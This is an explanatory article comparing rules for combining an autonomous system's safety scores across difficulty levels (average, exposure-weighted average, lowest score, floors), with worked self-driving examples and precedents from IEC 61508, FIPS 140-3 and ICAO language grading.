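# Lowest Score or Average: Combining an Autonomous System's Safety Results Across Difficulty Levels

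## Difficulty levels, scores and the rules that combine them

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or warehouse robot, that carries out a task without moment-to-moment human control. Before it goes into wide use, its maker, a regulator or an independent laboratory tests it, normally in more than one kind of condition, because a car that copes with light traffic on a dry afternoon may not cope with a van that swerves into its lane two metres ahead. The tests produce separate scores for easy, moderate and hard conditions.

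Most people who use the results want a single verdict. An authority has to let a car onto the road or refuse it, and a buyer wants to know which of two cars is safer. Giving them a verdict requires a rule that combines several scores into one result. The choice of rule matters because two rules can rank the same systems in opposite orders from the same scores. The two best-known rules are to take the average score or the lowest score. Existing test schemes use both, sometimes within a single programme.

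### What makes a situation easy or hard

In a cut-in, a car in the next lane moves into the space in front of a self-driving car. How hard this is to handle depends mostly on how much room the other car leaves and how much slower it is going. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for independent testers that combines both into one number, the least braking that would avoid a collision.

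A simplified version of that number takes one line of school physics. Suppose the self-driving car is closing on the other car at speed v, the gap between them is d, and the other car holds its speed. If the self-driving car brakes at once and evenly, it needs a deceleration of at least

a = v² / (2d)

Suppose the closing speed is 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. With a gap of 10 metres, the car needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is gentle. With 4 metres it needs 3.1 m/s², which is firm, and with 2 metres it needs 6.3 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. With 1.5 metres it would need 8.3 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver on an ordinary dry road.

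In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the dry-road limit at 7.06 m/s² and sort cut-ins into five bands. A cut-in is trivial below 0.27 m/s², low-risk from there to 1.96, medium-risk up to 4.41, high-risk up to 7.06 and infeasible beyond that. The cut-ins at 10, 4 and 2 metres fall into the low, medium and high bands. The testers draw no cases from the trivial or infeasible bands. Trivial cases offer no challenge, and even a perfect driver would crash in infeasible ones, so a crash there is no evidence against the system.

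A difficulty level is a set of test conditions that are about equally hard to handle safely. Difficulty can be measured by braking, but *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes time to collision, distance and the number of road users instead. With any of these measures, the level depends on the test conditions, not on the system under test. If a car with slow reactions hits a vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead in an easy test, the crash counts against the car's score at the easy level. If "hard" meant "where this car crashes", every car would do badly at the hard level by definition, and the level couldn't be used to compare cars.

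Three levels are enough for the arithmetic further on: easy (the trivial and low bands together), medium and hard.

### Where the system operates, how often, and with what harm

Makers design each self-driving car for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, lists the usual kinds of limit: environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For their own tests, Liu and colleagues chose city streets in the United States with a speed limit of 30 mph, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. A crash on a snowy motorway at midnight falls outside that domain, so it does not count towards the scores.

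A maker can remove some hard conditions by defining the domain narrowly. Excluding ice, for instance, keeps the braking limit high. On a surface with half the grip of dry asphalt, the limit would fall to about 3.5 m/s², and the 4-metre cut-in above would require nearly the car's maximum braking instead of just firm braking. Other hard conditions remain however narrow the domain is, because other people create them, for example by cutting in too closely on a sunny day.

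Exposure is the share of real use that falls in a given difficulty level. If nine in ten of the situations a car meets are easy, the exposure of the easy level is 90%. The exposures of all levels add up to 100%. The choice of unit matters because shares of miles, hours and encounters with other road users can differ for the same car. Here the unit is the situation, meaning one encounter that the system either handles safely or does not.

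Hard situations are usually rare, but not always, so difficulty and exposure need separate measurements. Children stepping off the kerb are a hard situation for a shuttle bus, but a shuttle whose route passes a school gate at the end of lessons may meet them every working day. The EU regulation comes close to treating difficulty and rarity as the same thing, because its "critical scenarios" include edge cases, which it illustrates with unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability.

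Severity, the amount of harm when the system fails, is a third quantity, and an easy situation can end in a worse crash than a hard one. Liu and colleagues grade crashes by the speed difference at impact, in four classes: up to 5 mph, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and above 15. If the self-driving car failed to brake at all in the 2-metre cut-in, it would hit the other car at 5 metres per second, about 11 mph, which is in the second-highest class. If the same car approached a stationary queue at 30 mph and the queue was visible from 100 metres away, it could stop in time by braking at only 0.9 m/s², so this situation is easy. But if its software missed the queue, the car would crash at 30 mph, far into the top class.

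### Scores, certificates and ratings

The score at a difficulty level is the share of situations in that level that the system handles safely. For a driving system, "safely" might mean without a collision, or with neither a collision nor a near miss. The system's performance profile is the list of its scores, one per level. With n levels, the scores are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and the matching exposures are e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The formulas below treat scores as exact, although real scores are estimates from a limited number of tests.

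A profile can support two kinds of verdict. One is a certificate, a yes-or-no approval for stated conditions. The EU's type-approval certificate for automated driving systems, for example, requires a demonstration that the system is free of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global rules under which an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave the member countries of its 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals six months to object to a draft regulation on approving such vehicles. The draft will be considered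 adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

"An overall level of risk" most naturally means one figure for the whole domain. "As well as a competent human driver" could mean on the whole or at every level of difficulty, and a system can meet the standard under one reading but not the other.

A rating is a graded result that lets people compare products. A familiar example is the star rating that Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, gives to cars. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. A certificate has one pass mark, so a system that passes narrowly gets the same certificate as one that passes by a wide margin. A rating uses several thresholds or a continuous scale to give makers a reason to improve beyond the legal minimum.

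### Four rules

The simplest rule is the plain average, which gives every level the same weight:

Plain average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Its result depends on how many levels the testers happen to have drawn. Split the hard level in two, and hard conditions count twice.

The exposure-weighted average multiplies each score by the share of use that falls in its level:

Exposure-weighted average = e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₙsₙ

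If the scores and exposures are accurate, this is the share of situations in real use that the system handles safely, and one minus it is the overall failure rate. Liu and colleagues write the crash rate in the same form, as an expected value over natural traffic, which adds up the chance of a crash in each course of events, weighted by how often that course occurs. Grouping the courses of events into difficulty levels gives the formula above.

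The lowest-score rule sets the result by the worst level alone:

Lowest score = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

This formula does not include exposures. A tester needs to know whether a level lies inside the operational design domain, but not whether it accounts for half of all use or a thousandth.

The last rule is a floor f, a minimum that each separate score must reach:

Pass if s₁ ≥ f, and s₂ ≥ f, and so on up to sₙ ≥ f; otherwise fail

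The rules differ most in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high score at one level can make up for a low score at another. Under the plain average, a point gained at the easy level cancels a point lost at the hard level. Under the exposure-weighted average, the trade-off depends on how much of the system's use falls at each level. If 90% of use is at the easy level and 1% at the hard level, a gain of about a hundredth of a point at the easy level cancels the loss of a whole point at the hard level. The lowest-score rule and the floor allow no compensation.

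Testers can also use a pass-all test, which requires a system to succeed in every case. Liu and colleagues use one for driving skills such as responding to a cut-in. They run each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the skill. This sets a floor of 100% on every level, but only over the cases tested.

Every score reaches 95% exactly when the lowest score does, so a floor of 95% is the same as a lowest-score rule with a pass mark of 95%. Likewise, if star bands apply the same floors to every score, the rating depends only on the lowest score. Suppose a rating requires 80% at every level for one star, 85% for two, 90% for three, 95% for four and 99% for five. A system that scores 99.9%, 99% and 90% meets the five-star floor at two levels but gets three stars because its lowest score is 90%. The bands in Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol*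 (2026) have this form once the scheme's transition years are over.

The equivalence holds only when the floors are equal. If the floors are 99.9% for easy, 99% for medium and 90% for hard, the system just described passes, while a system scoring 99.5%, 99% and 97% fails on the easy level, even though its lowest score is seven points higher. With unequal floors, each score has to be compared with its own floor, so the lowest score alone doesn't determine whether a system passes.

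### Two systems, one set of tests

In this example, the systems with those two profiles, A and B respectively, face the same mix of use, which is 90% easy, 9% medium and 1% hard. The figures are invented, but the mix is plausible. In Liu and colleagues' cut-in bands, roughly 90% of human drivers' braking in recorded cut-ins falls in the trivial and low bands, 9% in the medium band and 1% in the high band. Over 10,000 situations, the two systems fail as follows.

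| Level | Situations | A's score | A's failures | B's score | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 99.9% | 9 | 99.5% | 45 |
| Medium | 900 | 99.0% | 9 | 99.0% | 9 |
| Hard | 100 | 90.0% | 10 | 97.0% | 3 |
| All | 10,000 | | 28 | | 57 |

At the medium level there is nothing to choose between them. B has 36 more failures than A in easy situations and 7 fewer in hard ones, which leaves B with about twice as many failures in total. The rules then give these results:

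| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.3% | 98.5% | B |
| Exposure-weighted average | 99.72% | 99.43% | A |
| Lowest score | 90.0% | 97.0% | B |
| Floor of 95% on every level | fail | pass | B |

The exposure-weighted averages differ by only 0.29 of a percentage point because both systems nearly always succeed, but that difference means 28 failures per 10,000 for A against 57 for B. The two rules can also lead to opposite certification decisions from the same test records. An authority that required an exposure-weighted average of at least 99.5% would approve A and refuse B, while one that required 95% at every level would approve B and refuse A.

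The table gives every failure the same weight. Suppose instead that a failure at the hard level does k times the harm of a failure at either of the other levels. A's total harm is then 18 + 10k and B's is 54 + 3k. These are equal when k is a little over 5. If k is higher, B does less total harm even though it fails more often. The value of k has to come from injury data, because the scores and exposures don't determine it.

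The results in the second table are all calculated correctly. A is better on the exposure-weighted average, which measures how often a system will fail across everything it meets. B is better on the lowest score, which measures how well a system copes in the conditions it handles worst.

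## The case for averaging by how often each level occurs

Supporters of the exposure-weighted average care about how many people a system will hurt. A pedestrian's broken leg is just as bad in an easy situation as in a hard one. On this view, a safety verdict should depend on the expected total number of injuries across all levels, so a high failure rate in rare situations matters only as much as it adds to that total.

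### Harm as a sum over levels

The exposure-weighted average counts failures. Counting injuries takes one more factor for each level, the severity h, which is the average number of injuries per failure at that level. Since 1 − s is the failure rate, the formula is:

Expected harm per situation = e₁(1 − s₁)h₁ + e₂(1 − s₂)h₂ + … + eₙ(1 − sₙ)hₙ

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the same calculation for vehicle approval. For each scenario, they multiply the probability of a crash by its consequences for the car's occupants and other road users, and by the scenario's exposure. They then add up the products over the whole operational design domain. One practical reason they give for this method is that road authorities want results they can explain to politicians and the public, and most people already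 understand the idea of risk.

Choosing the system with the smallest sum minimises expected injuries. Suppose either of two systems could drive the same fleet on the same streets, where it would meet N situations a year. The expected number of injuries a year is N times the system's sum. Because N is the same for both, the system with the smaller sum will injure fewer people on average, however each system's performance varies across difficulty levels. If another rule ranks the pair the other way round, an authority that follows it will choose the system with more expected injuries.

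Suppose that one in ten failures of systems A and B causes an injury at the easy and medium levels, and three in ten at the hard level. Over 10,000 situations, A has 18 failures at the two lower levels and 10 at the hard level, which would cause 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8 injuries. B has 54 and 3, which would cause 5.4 + 0.9 = 6.3. An authority that prefers B because its lowest score is better accepts 150 more injuries per million situations than it would with A.

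The formula doesn't inherently favour easy conditions. Raising A's hard-level score from 90% to 93% would prevent as many injuries as removing all its easy-level failures. If severity is the same at every level, ranking systems by expected harm gives the same order as ranking them by the exposure-weighted average.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary conditions contribute a lot to the total. Liu and colleagues cite a study which found that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a share of crashes, not of injuries, and it is high partly because so much driving is ordinary. But the formula includes this effect by multiplying each level's failure rate by how often the level occurs, while a rule based only on the most demanding conditions would leave it out.

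### Testing rare situations more often than they occur

Measuring the sum directly is slow. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, which presents a simulation platform for testing driving software, put safety-critical situations at about one in every 30,000 miles. A tester who sampled real traffic would spend nearly all the time watching a car do nothing difficult. Importance sampling is a way to test the dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so:

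1. Estimate P(x), the frequency of each situation x in real use.
2. Choose a test frequency q(x) that is higher than P(x) for dangerous situations and lower for the others. It must stay above zero wherever the system could fail.
3. Run the tests at these frequencies, and record 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
4. Multiply each result by the weight P(x)/q(x), then average over all the tests.

The correction works because q cancels out. In a long run of tests, situation x turns up with frequency q(x), and each appearance counts P(x)/q(x) times, so its total weight matches its real frequency, P(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the whole test programme equals the true failure rate. If the tester records injuries instead of failures in step 3, the same procedure estimates expected harm.

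Suppose 99% of real situations are routine and 1% are hard, and that a system fails in one routine situation in 5,000 and one hard situation in 10. Its true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 11.98 per 10,000 situations. The tester, who doesn't know this, runs 10,000 tests, half of them routine and half hard. If the failures come out exactly as expected, the results are:

| Situations | Share of real use | Share of tests | Tests | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
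|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 5,000 | 500 | 0.02 | 10.00 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 10,000 | 501 | | 11.98 |

The weighted total is 11.98 per 10,000, which is the true rate. Without the weights, the tester would have reported a failure rate of 5%, about forty times too high. The oversampling also reduces the typical error to about 2 failures per 10,000, compared with 3.5 if the tester had drawn the 10,000 tests from the real mix. Matching that precision with the real mix would take about 29,000 tests.

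An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in any one test programme. In the example, a routine failure counts 99 times as much as a hard one, and the tester expects to see only one routine failure. More than a third of the time there would be none, and the estimate would be about 10 instead of 12. Xu and colleagues cite research in which classical importance sampling consistently underestimated risk for complex systems. This can happen when the tester oversamples the situations that look dangerous while the system has an unsuspected weakness somewhere else.

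Liu and colleagues use importance sampling in their Driving Intelligence Test, a simulation that estimates a car's crash rate in natural traffic. At each moment their software finds the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes its risky moves more likely, while the other vehicles drive naturally. Suppose a real driver would cut in dangerously at some moment with probability 1 in 10,000, and the simulation raises this to 1 in 100. If a crash follows, it counts as a hundredth of a crash, because the real probability is a hundredth of the simulated one. A crash's weight is the product of these ratios over all the moments of the drive.

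The researchers judge which moves are risky by using a model of human driving as a stand-in for the system under test. Moves that the software handles badly but a person would handle easily therefore get less emphasis than they should, although they mix in some natural behaviour to reduce this problem. The result also depends on how well P(x) matches real traffic.

### Positive risk balance and the French equivalence principle

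The best-known standard built on total harm is positive risk balance, which requires a self-driving car to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces it to an ethics commission that reported to the German transport ministry in 2017. The commission held that licensing automated systems was unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If that condition was met, it would accept risks that no available technology could remove. The German car industry has since made the principle its main guide to acceptable safety.

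In the formula, the car's sum has to be smaller than the sum for human drivers with the same exposures, and it is hard to match the exposures. Koopman and Widen report that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. If human drivers split their miles equally between the two, with a death rate of 1 on the turnpike and 5 on the other roads, their average would be 3. A self-driving car that used only the turnpike and had a rate of 2 would look a third safer than these drivers, though it would be twice as dangerous as they are on the same road.

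Most public claims about robotaxis take this form. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative doubts that anyone yet knows how a robotaxi trip compares with an equivalent trip by a human driver. For deaths, 127 million miles is too short a distance to tell, because human drivers would have caused fewer than two at the American rate of roughly one per 74 million miles given by Koopman and Widen.

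France has applied a similar test to public transport for longer. Engineers know it as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". The current legal term is GAME, "globally at least equivalent". A decree of May 2003 required new or modified systems such as metros and trams to be at least as safe overall, for users, staff and third parties, as the existing system or comparable ones. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, quotes the decree in its guidance. Its *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains how the same principle now applies to automated road transport for passengers and freight.

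The method resembles the expected-harm formula. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) has operators estimate the severity and frequency of an accident, and it defines exposure as the share of operating time spent in a given situation. It also provides for splitting a quantitative safety target among dangerous situations, so that each has its own allowance. Separately from GAME, French operators must show that the system can run safely on each particular route, because every route has its own risks, so a good overall level doesn't excuse an unsafe junction.

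### Benchmark averages that do not measure harm

Researchers who build driving software also publish averages, but most of these averages are not estimates of harm. Many come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare eight planners, the programs that decide where a car goes. The score for a route is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The leaderboard averages these scores over the routes.

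The leaderboard's routes don't reflect how often situations occur in real driving. Their traffic scenarios come from a US government list of situations that typically precede crashes, and each route counts equally, however often a car would meet similar conditions. The choice of routes can change the ranking. TF++, a planner that uses a camera and a laser scanner, came first of the eight planners on individual scenarios with 55.9, but fourth on complete routes with 53.6, behind three planners that scored between 72 and 75. The 53.6 is the unweighted average of its scores on four sets of routes, which were 90.2, 66.4, 55.3 and 2.5. With different weights, the same four scores could average anywhere from 2.5 to 90.2.

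The score also mixes safety with progress and doesn't take injuries into account. A car that stops halfway without an infraction gets 50, and so does one that finishes after infractions whose weights add up to one.

Bench2Drive, another set of tests in CARLA, consists of 220 routes chosen because they are safety-critical. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving program that succeeds on 42.4% of them, more than the eight others it lists. Because the routes were chosen this way, the program would not necessarily fail on more than half of real trips. The paper also tests the program on recorded street scenes, where it planned four seconds ahead and collided in 61 of 12,146. At that rate it would crash about every 13 minutes in ordinary driving, but the makers of that dataset left out trivial scenes and concentrated on complex ones. Estimating harm from any of these scores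 would require importance-sampling weights, which depend on how often each route or scene really occurs. The scores are still useful for comparing programs on the same tasks.

### A lower total with a higher risk for some people

The main moral objection to averaging is that a total leaves out who gets hurt. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives two imaginary cases in his 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* In one, every car in the United States becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. In the other, total deaths fall by almost half and robotaxi riders face no risk of death, but the risk to poorer pedestrians triples.

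The pedestrian example isolates the moral point better than the more striking one about schoolchildren, because passengers get the benefit while people who never chose to ride carry the extra risk. The schoolchildren example combines several objections, since the victims are vulnerable, the cars break the law, and one defect causes every death. Someone who judges systems by total harm would want that defect fixed as urgently as anyone, because no other repair would save so many lives. Koopman also spends much of the essay predicting what the public will accept, which is a different question from what is right.

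This kind of shift could happen unintentionally. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) found that planning software that minimises risk from the car's own point of view can increase the risk to other road users. When the software balanced the risks of everyone on the road, total risk fell the most and the car took on slightly more risk itself. Including everyone in the sum is therefore part of the remedy, but the sum can still fall while one group's share of it rises.

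One reply is to keep the sum but change the severities, so that an injury to a pedestrian counts for more than an injury to a passenger. Koopman asks whether a pedestrian's death should then count twice as much, or three times. In his example, robotaxis triple pedestrian deaths from the 2022 figure of 7,522 to 22,566 and eliminate about 32,500 other deaths. With a weight of two, the weighted total falls from about 47,500 to 45,100 and the robotaxis pass. With a weight of three, it rises from about 55,000 to 67,700 and they fail. Koopman's deeper objection is that any single weighted figure lets one group's interests override another's, whatever the weights.

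He prefers separate requirements, all of which a vehicle must meet. One is positive risk balance, and another is that no identifiable group of road users should face a substantially higher risk. In effect, the requirements set a minimum level of safety for each group, and expected harm is used to choose among the systems that meet it. Koopman and Widen cite a similar recommendation from a 2020 European Commission ethics report, that no category of road user should be at greater risk of harm even if the total falls. The German commission also wanted risk to vulnerable road users kept as low as possible. However, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the EU and UN rules it examined do not make clear how to deal in practice with matters beyond net accident statistics.

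Supporters of averaging can object that a floor may reject a system that would save lives overall. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A floor for pedestrians would reject this vehicle even though it saves 900 lives on balance. A weighted average would reject it only if one pedestrian's death counted as worse than the deaths of ten occupants, which few people would defend. Koopman accepts that meeting requirements beyond reducing total deaths may at first save somewhat fewer lives. The loss is smaller if the maker can correct the fault quickly, or can keep the vehicle out of places where it endangers pedestrians while still running it elsewhere.

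Taking the lowest score across difficulty levels would not fully meet the objection, because the score for a single level can also hide poor results on one group of situations. Suppose a tenth of the situations at the hard level involve pedestrians at night and the rest are close cut-ins by other cars. A system that handles 99% of the cut-ins and 79% of the pedestrian situations scores 97% for the level. It would meet a 95% minimum while failing in about one in five of the pedestrian situations. To protect those pedestrians, testers have to score these situations separately and set a minimum for that score.

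## The case for taking the lowest score

An average across difficulty levels can hide failure at an entire level, whereas a single level's score can hide only weak spots within it. If hard situations make up 1% of use, a system that always fails in them and never fails elsewhere has an exposure-weighted average of 99%. An authority that looked only at the average could approve the system for conditions in which it has never worked. Under the lowest-score rule, the system would score zero.

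### A promise about every approved condition

An authority that certifies a system for stated conditions tells the public that it can rely on the system in each of them. People rely on it in one situation at a time. When a child steps in front of a driverless shuttle at dusk, the thousands of easy encounters the shuttle handled earlier that week do not protect the child. For a person in a hard situation, only the score for hard situations matters, and there system A from the worked example fails 10% of the time and system B fails 3%.

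A supporter of averaging can reply that nobody knows in advance which situations they will meet. Someone who expects the usual mix of 90% easy, 9% medium and 1% hard situations runs about half as much risk with A as with B, and would sensibly choose A. This is a good reply for people who meet the usual mix, but not for someone who crosses the road every day at a blind bend. If medium situations stay at 9%, B is safer for anyone who meets hard situations more than about 5% of the time.

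The authority may not know what mix of difficulty levels the system will face. A new kind of system has no record of use, and the operator can change the mix after approval. For example, if a driverless taxi firm is certified for a whole city and then wins a contract for school runs, its cars will meet more children at the kerb under the same certificate.

Other people can also choose which situations the system faces. A driver who wants to stage a crash for the insurance money would pick the kind of cut-in that the self-driving car handles worst, so records of ordinary traffic would be a poor guide to how often the car meets it.

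### The average under the least favourable mix

The lowest score has an exact meaning for someone who doesn't know the exposures. Let m be the lowest of the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Every score is at least m, no exposure is negative, and the exposures add up to 1, so

e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₙsₙ ≥ e₁m + e₂m + … + eₙm = m

The two sides are equal when all use falls in the lowest-scoring level, so the lowest score is the exposure-weighted average under the mix of levels least favourable to the system. If the scores are accurate, the system will handle at least a share m of situations safely under any mix, which means at least 90% for A and at least 97% for B.

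Decision theorists use the term maximin for choosing the option with the best worst case. This strategy suits an authority that knows nothing about the mix of difficulty levels, or one that expects an opponent to choose the mix. In both cases B is the better choice.

However, authorities usually know something about the mix of situations a car will meet. The least favourable mix for A is one in which every situation is a hard one, such as a close cut-in. An authority with traffic records like those of Liu and colleagues might estimate that 1% of situations are hard. Even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the authority would be right to expect fewer failures from A, because A loses its advantage only when hard situations reach about 5%.

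The guarantee also covers only changes in the mix of levels. An opponent who can choose the situations within a level can push the share that the system handles safely below the lowest score, as with the night-time pedestrians in the earlier example.

The result also depends on how severe the failures are. If the authority cares about injuries, the least favourable mix puts all use at the level with the most injuries per situation, and that level may not have the lowest score. Suppose a system scores 97% at one level and 99% at another, and someone is injured in one failure in ten at the first level and one in two at the second. The first level then produces 3 injuries per 1,000 situations and the second produces 5. Under the lowest-score rule, the authority would focus on the first level, even though it produces fewer injuries.

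### Functional safety: parts that must all work

Engineers have used lowest-score rules for decades, and supporters often cite their standards as precedents. The best known is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipeline rises too far. Engineers grade each safety function from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the most reliable. *Concepts and Requirements*, a textbook summary from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the range of failure rates at each level for functions needed no more than once a year. A SIL 1 function fails between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is needed, a SIL 2 function fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter.

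The lowest-score rule appears in the hardware part of the standard, in a clause about functions that depend on a single chain of subsystems. According to the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1999), the subsystem with the lowest level sets the highest level that anyone may claim for the whole function. In the draft's example, the subsystems are at SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 1, so the highest level anyone may claim for the function is SIL 1. The rule makes sense for the pipeline because even an excellent valve is useless if the sensor misses the rise in pressure or the control unit fails to react.

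The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects a third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of the third edition, IEC (2025), still includes a diagram for working out the maximum level of a series of elements.

In this standard the lowest level caps what an engineer may claim, but it does not measure the chain's reliability. For small probabilities, a chain's failure probability is roughly the sum of its parts' probabilities. Two parts that each fail 8 times in 1,000 are both in the SIL 2 band, but a chain of the two fails about 16 times in 1,000, which is SIL 1. The IEC therefore also requires engineers to calculate the failure probability of the whole function and meet a target for it.

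In their lecture slides *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the IEC has a cap as well as a calculation to stop designers from using over-optimistic probabilities to justify hardware that is too simple. They also ask whether such prescriptive rules can be "a false comfort", but conclude that the rules are useful for preserving good practice.

In *Combination of safety integrity levels (SILs)* (2008), Langeron, Barros and colleagues tested the rules for combining levels against a more detailed probability model. They found the rules cautious in many cases, but not all. When every subsystem in the standard's five-part example was near the weak end of its band, the system sometimes reached only SIL 1, although the rules gave SIL 2.

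That five-part example also shows that the standard allows for compensation when one part can stand in for another, so engineers take the lowest level only where every part has to work. Two channels run side by side, and either can do the job alone. One has parts at SIL 3 and SIL 2, so it counts as SIL 2. The other has parts at SIL 2 and SIL 1, so it counts as SIL 1. Because each channel backs up the other, the pair may claim SIL 3, one level above the better channel. Both channels feed a final part at SIL 2, which brings the whole system back down to SIL 2.

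### Cryptographic modules: areas that an attacker can choose between

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that protects secret keys and encrypts data. Laboratories assess a module in 11 areas, such as its interfaces, user authentication and physical security. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* notes that each area has four levels and that a module's level in one area can differ from its overall level. The overall level is the lowest of the area levels, a rule that the standard's 2001 predecessor, FIPS 140-2, spelled out for the areas that have levels.

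The case for taking the lowest score here is that an attacker can go for the weakest part. At level 4 for physical security, according to SecureW2, a module must respond to abnormal voltages and temperatures and erase its secrets as soon as someone tries to break in. At level 1 for authentication, a module need only keep different roles and services logically separate, without checking who is using it. If a module combined the two, a thief who could reach its controls would not need to open the casing. The average of the two levels, 2.5, would not accurately describe either the casing or the log-in.

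This reasoning is close to that of the least favourable mix, since an attacker who knows the module's weak area will put all his effort there. The match isn't perfect, because some areas are not routes of attack. For example, in the summary table by atsec (2019), a security testing company, the module specification area concerns describing the module properly, and the same description is required at all four levels.

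### Pilots' English: abilities needed together

The International Civil Aviation Organization is the United Nations agency for civil aviation. From March 2008 it required pilots and air traffic controllers to show that they could speak and understand the language used on the radio, usually English. Examiners grade each person from 1 to 6 on six skills: pronunciation, structure (grammar), vocabulary, fluency, comprehension and interactions. Level 4 is the minimum for working on the radio.

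ICAO (2010), the agency's manual on these requirements, states that the final grade is the lowest of the six, not their average. A pilot with five grades of 6 and a 3 for pronunciation averages 5.5 but receives a final grade of 3, which is below the minimum. To explain the rule, the manual gives the similar example of pilots who reach level 4 in everything except pronunciation and so may not be understood by the controllers they have to talk to.

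ICAO's lowest-grade rule makes sense because a single radio call uses nearly all of the skills. A wide vocabulary doesn't help a controller who cannot make out the words. The manual puts comprehension at half the linguistic workload of spoken communication. Anyone designing a weighted average would have to take that into account, but examiners who use the lowest grade need no weights.

The six skills are not difficulty levels, though. The manual handles difficulty differently, by setting a lower standard for hard conditions. At level 4, comprehension must be mostly accurate on common, work-related topics, but the person may be slower or need to ask for clarification when something unexpected happens. Grammatical errors are also acceptable, particularly in unusual circumstances, as long as they rarely interfere with meaning.

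ICAO still limits how far performance may drop in unexpected situations. Someone who fails to understand a clear but unexpected message even after asking for clarification should get a lower grade, and someone who can manage only routine calls in ideal conditions is at level 3. In effect, ICAO sets a minimum standard for both routine and unexpected situations, with a lower one for the unexpected.

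### Difficulty levels are not links in a chain

Supporters of the lowest-score rule sometimes cite the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The saying fits the radio call and the pipeline, where the sensor, control unit and valve all have to respond to the same rise in pressure. But a car meets its difficulty levels one situation at a time. If it brakes safely for a gentle cut-in, nobody is hurt, whatever it would have done in a close one.

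The arithmetic for a chain of parts also differs from the arithmetic for difficulty levels. If the parts of a chain fail independently, the chance that all of them work is the product of their separate chances, which can never exceed the lowest of them. An engineer who takes the lowest level in a chain is therefore being generous to it, and has to add a calculation for the whole function. For difficulty levels, the share of situations handled safely is the exposure-weighted average of the scores, which can never be below the lowest score, so an assessor who takes the lowest score is being strict with the system.

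A passenger wants every situation in a journey to go well. For A and B, the chance of a journey with no failure depends on which situations it contains. The figures below assume that failures are independent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 90% | 97% |
| No failure in 90 easy, 9 medium and 1 hard situation | 75% | 56% |
| No failure in 9 easy and 1 hard situation | 89% | 93% |

In the usual mix, A is much more likely than B to complete the journey without a failure. Its weakest link is weaker than B's, but the chain has ninety easy links and only one hard one. B does better on the short route, where one situation in ten is hard. The chain argument therefore still depends on exposure, because the number of links at each level is the system's exposure to that level.

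FIPS 140-3 supports the lowest-score rule for difficulty levels more directly than the other two precedents do, but only where someone can choose the conditions to cause a failure. Thieves might do this to a security robot or a delivery drone. The precedent applies less to a car in ordinary traffic, where most drivers who cut in are only trying to change lanes.

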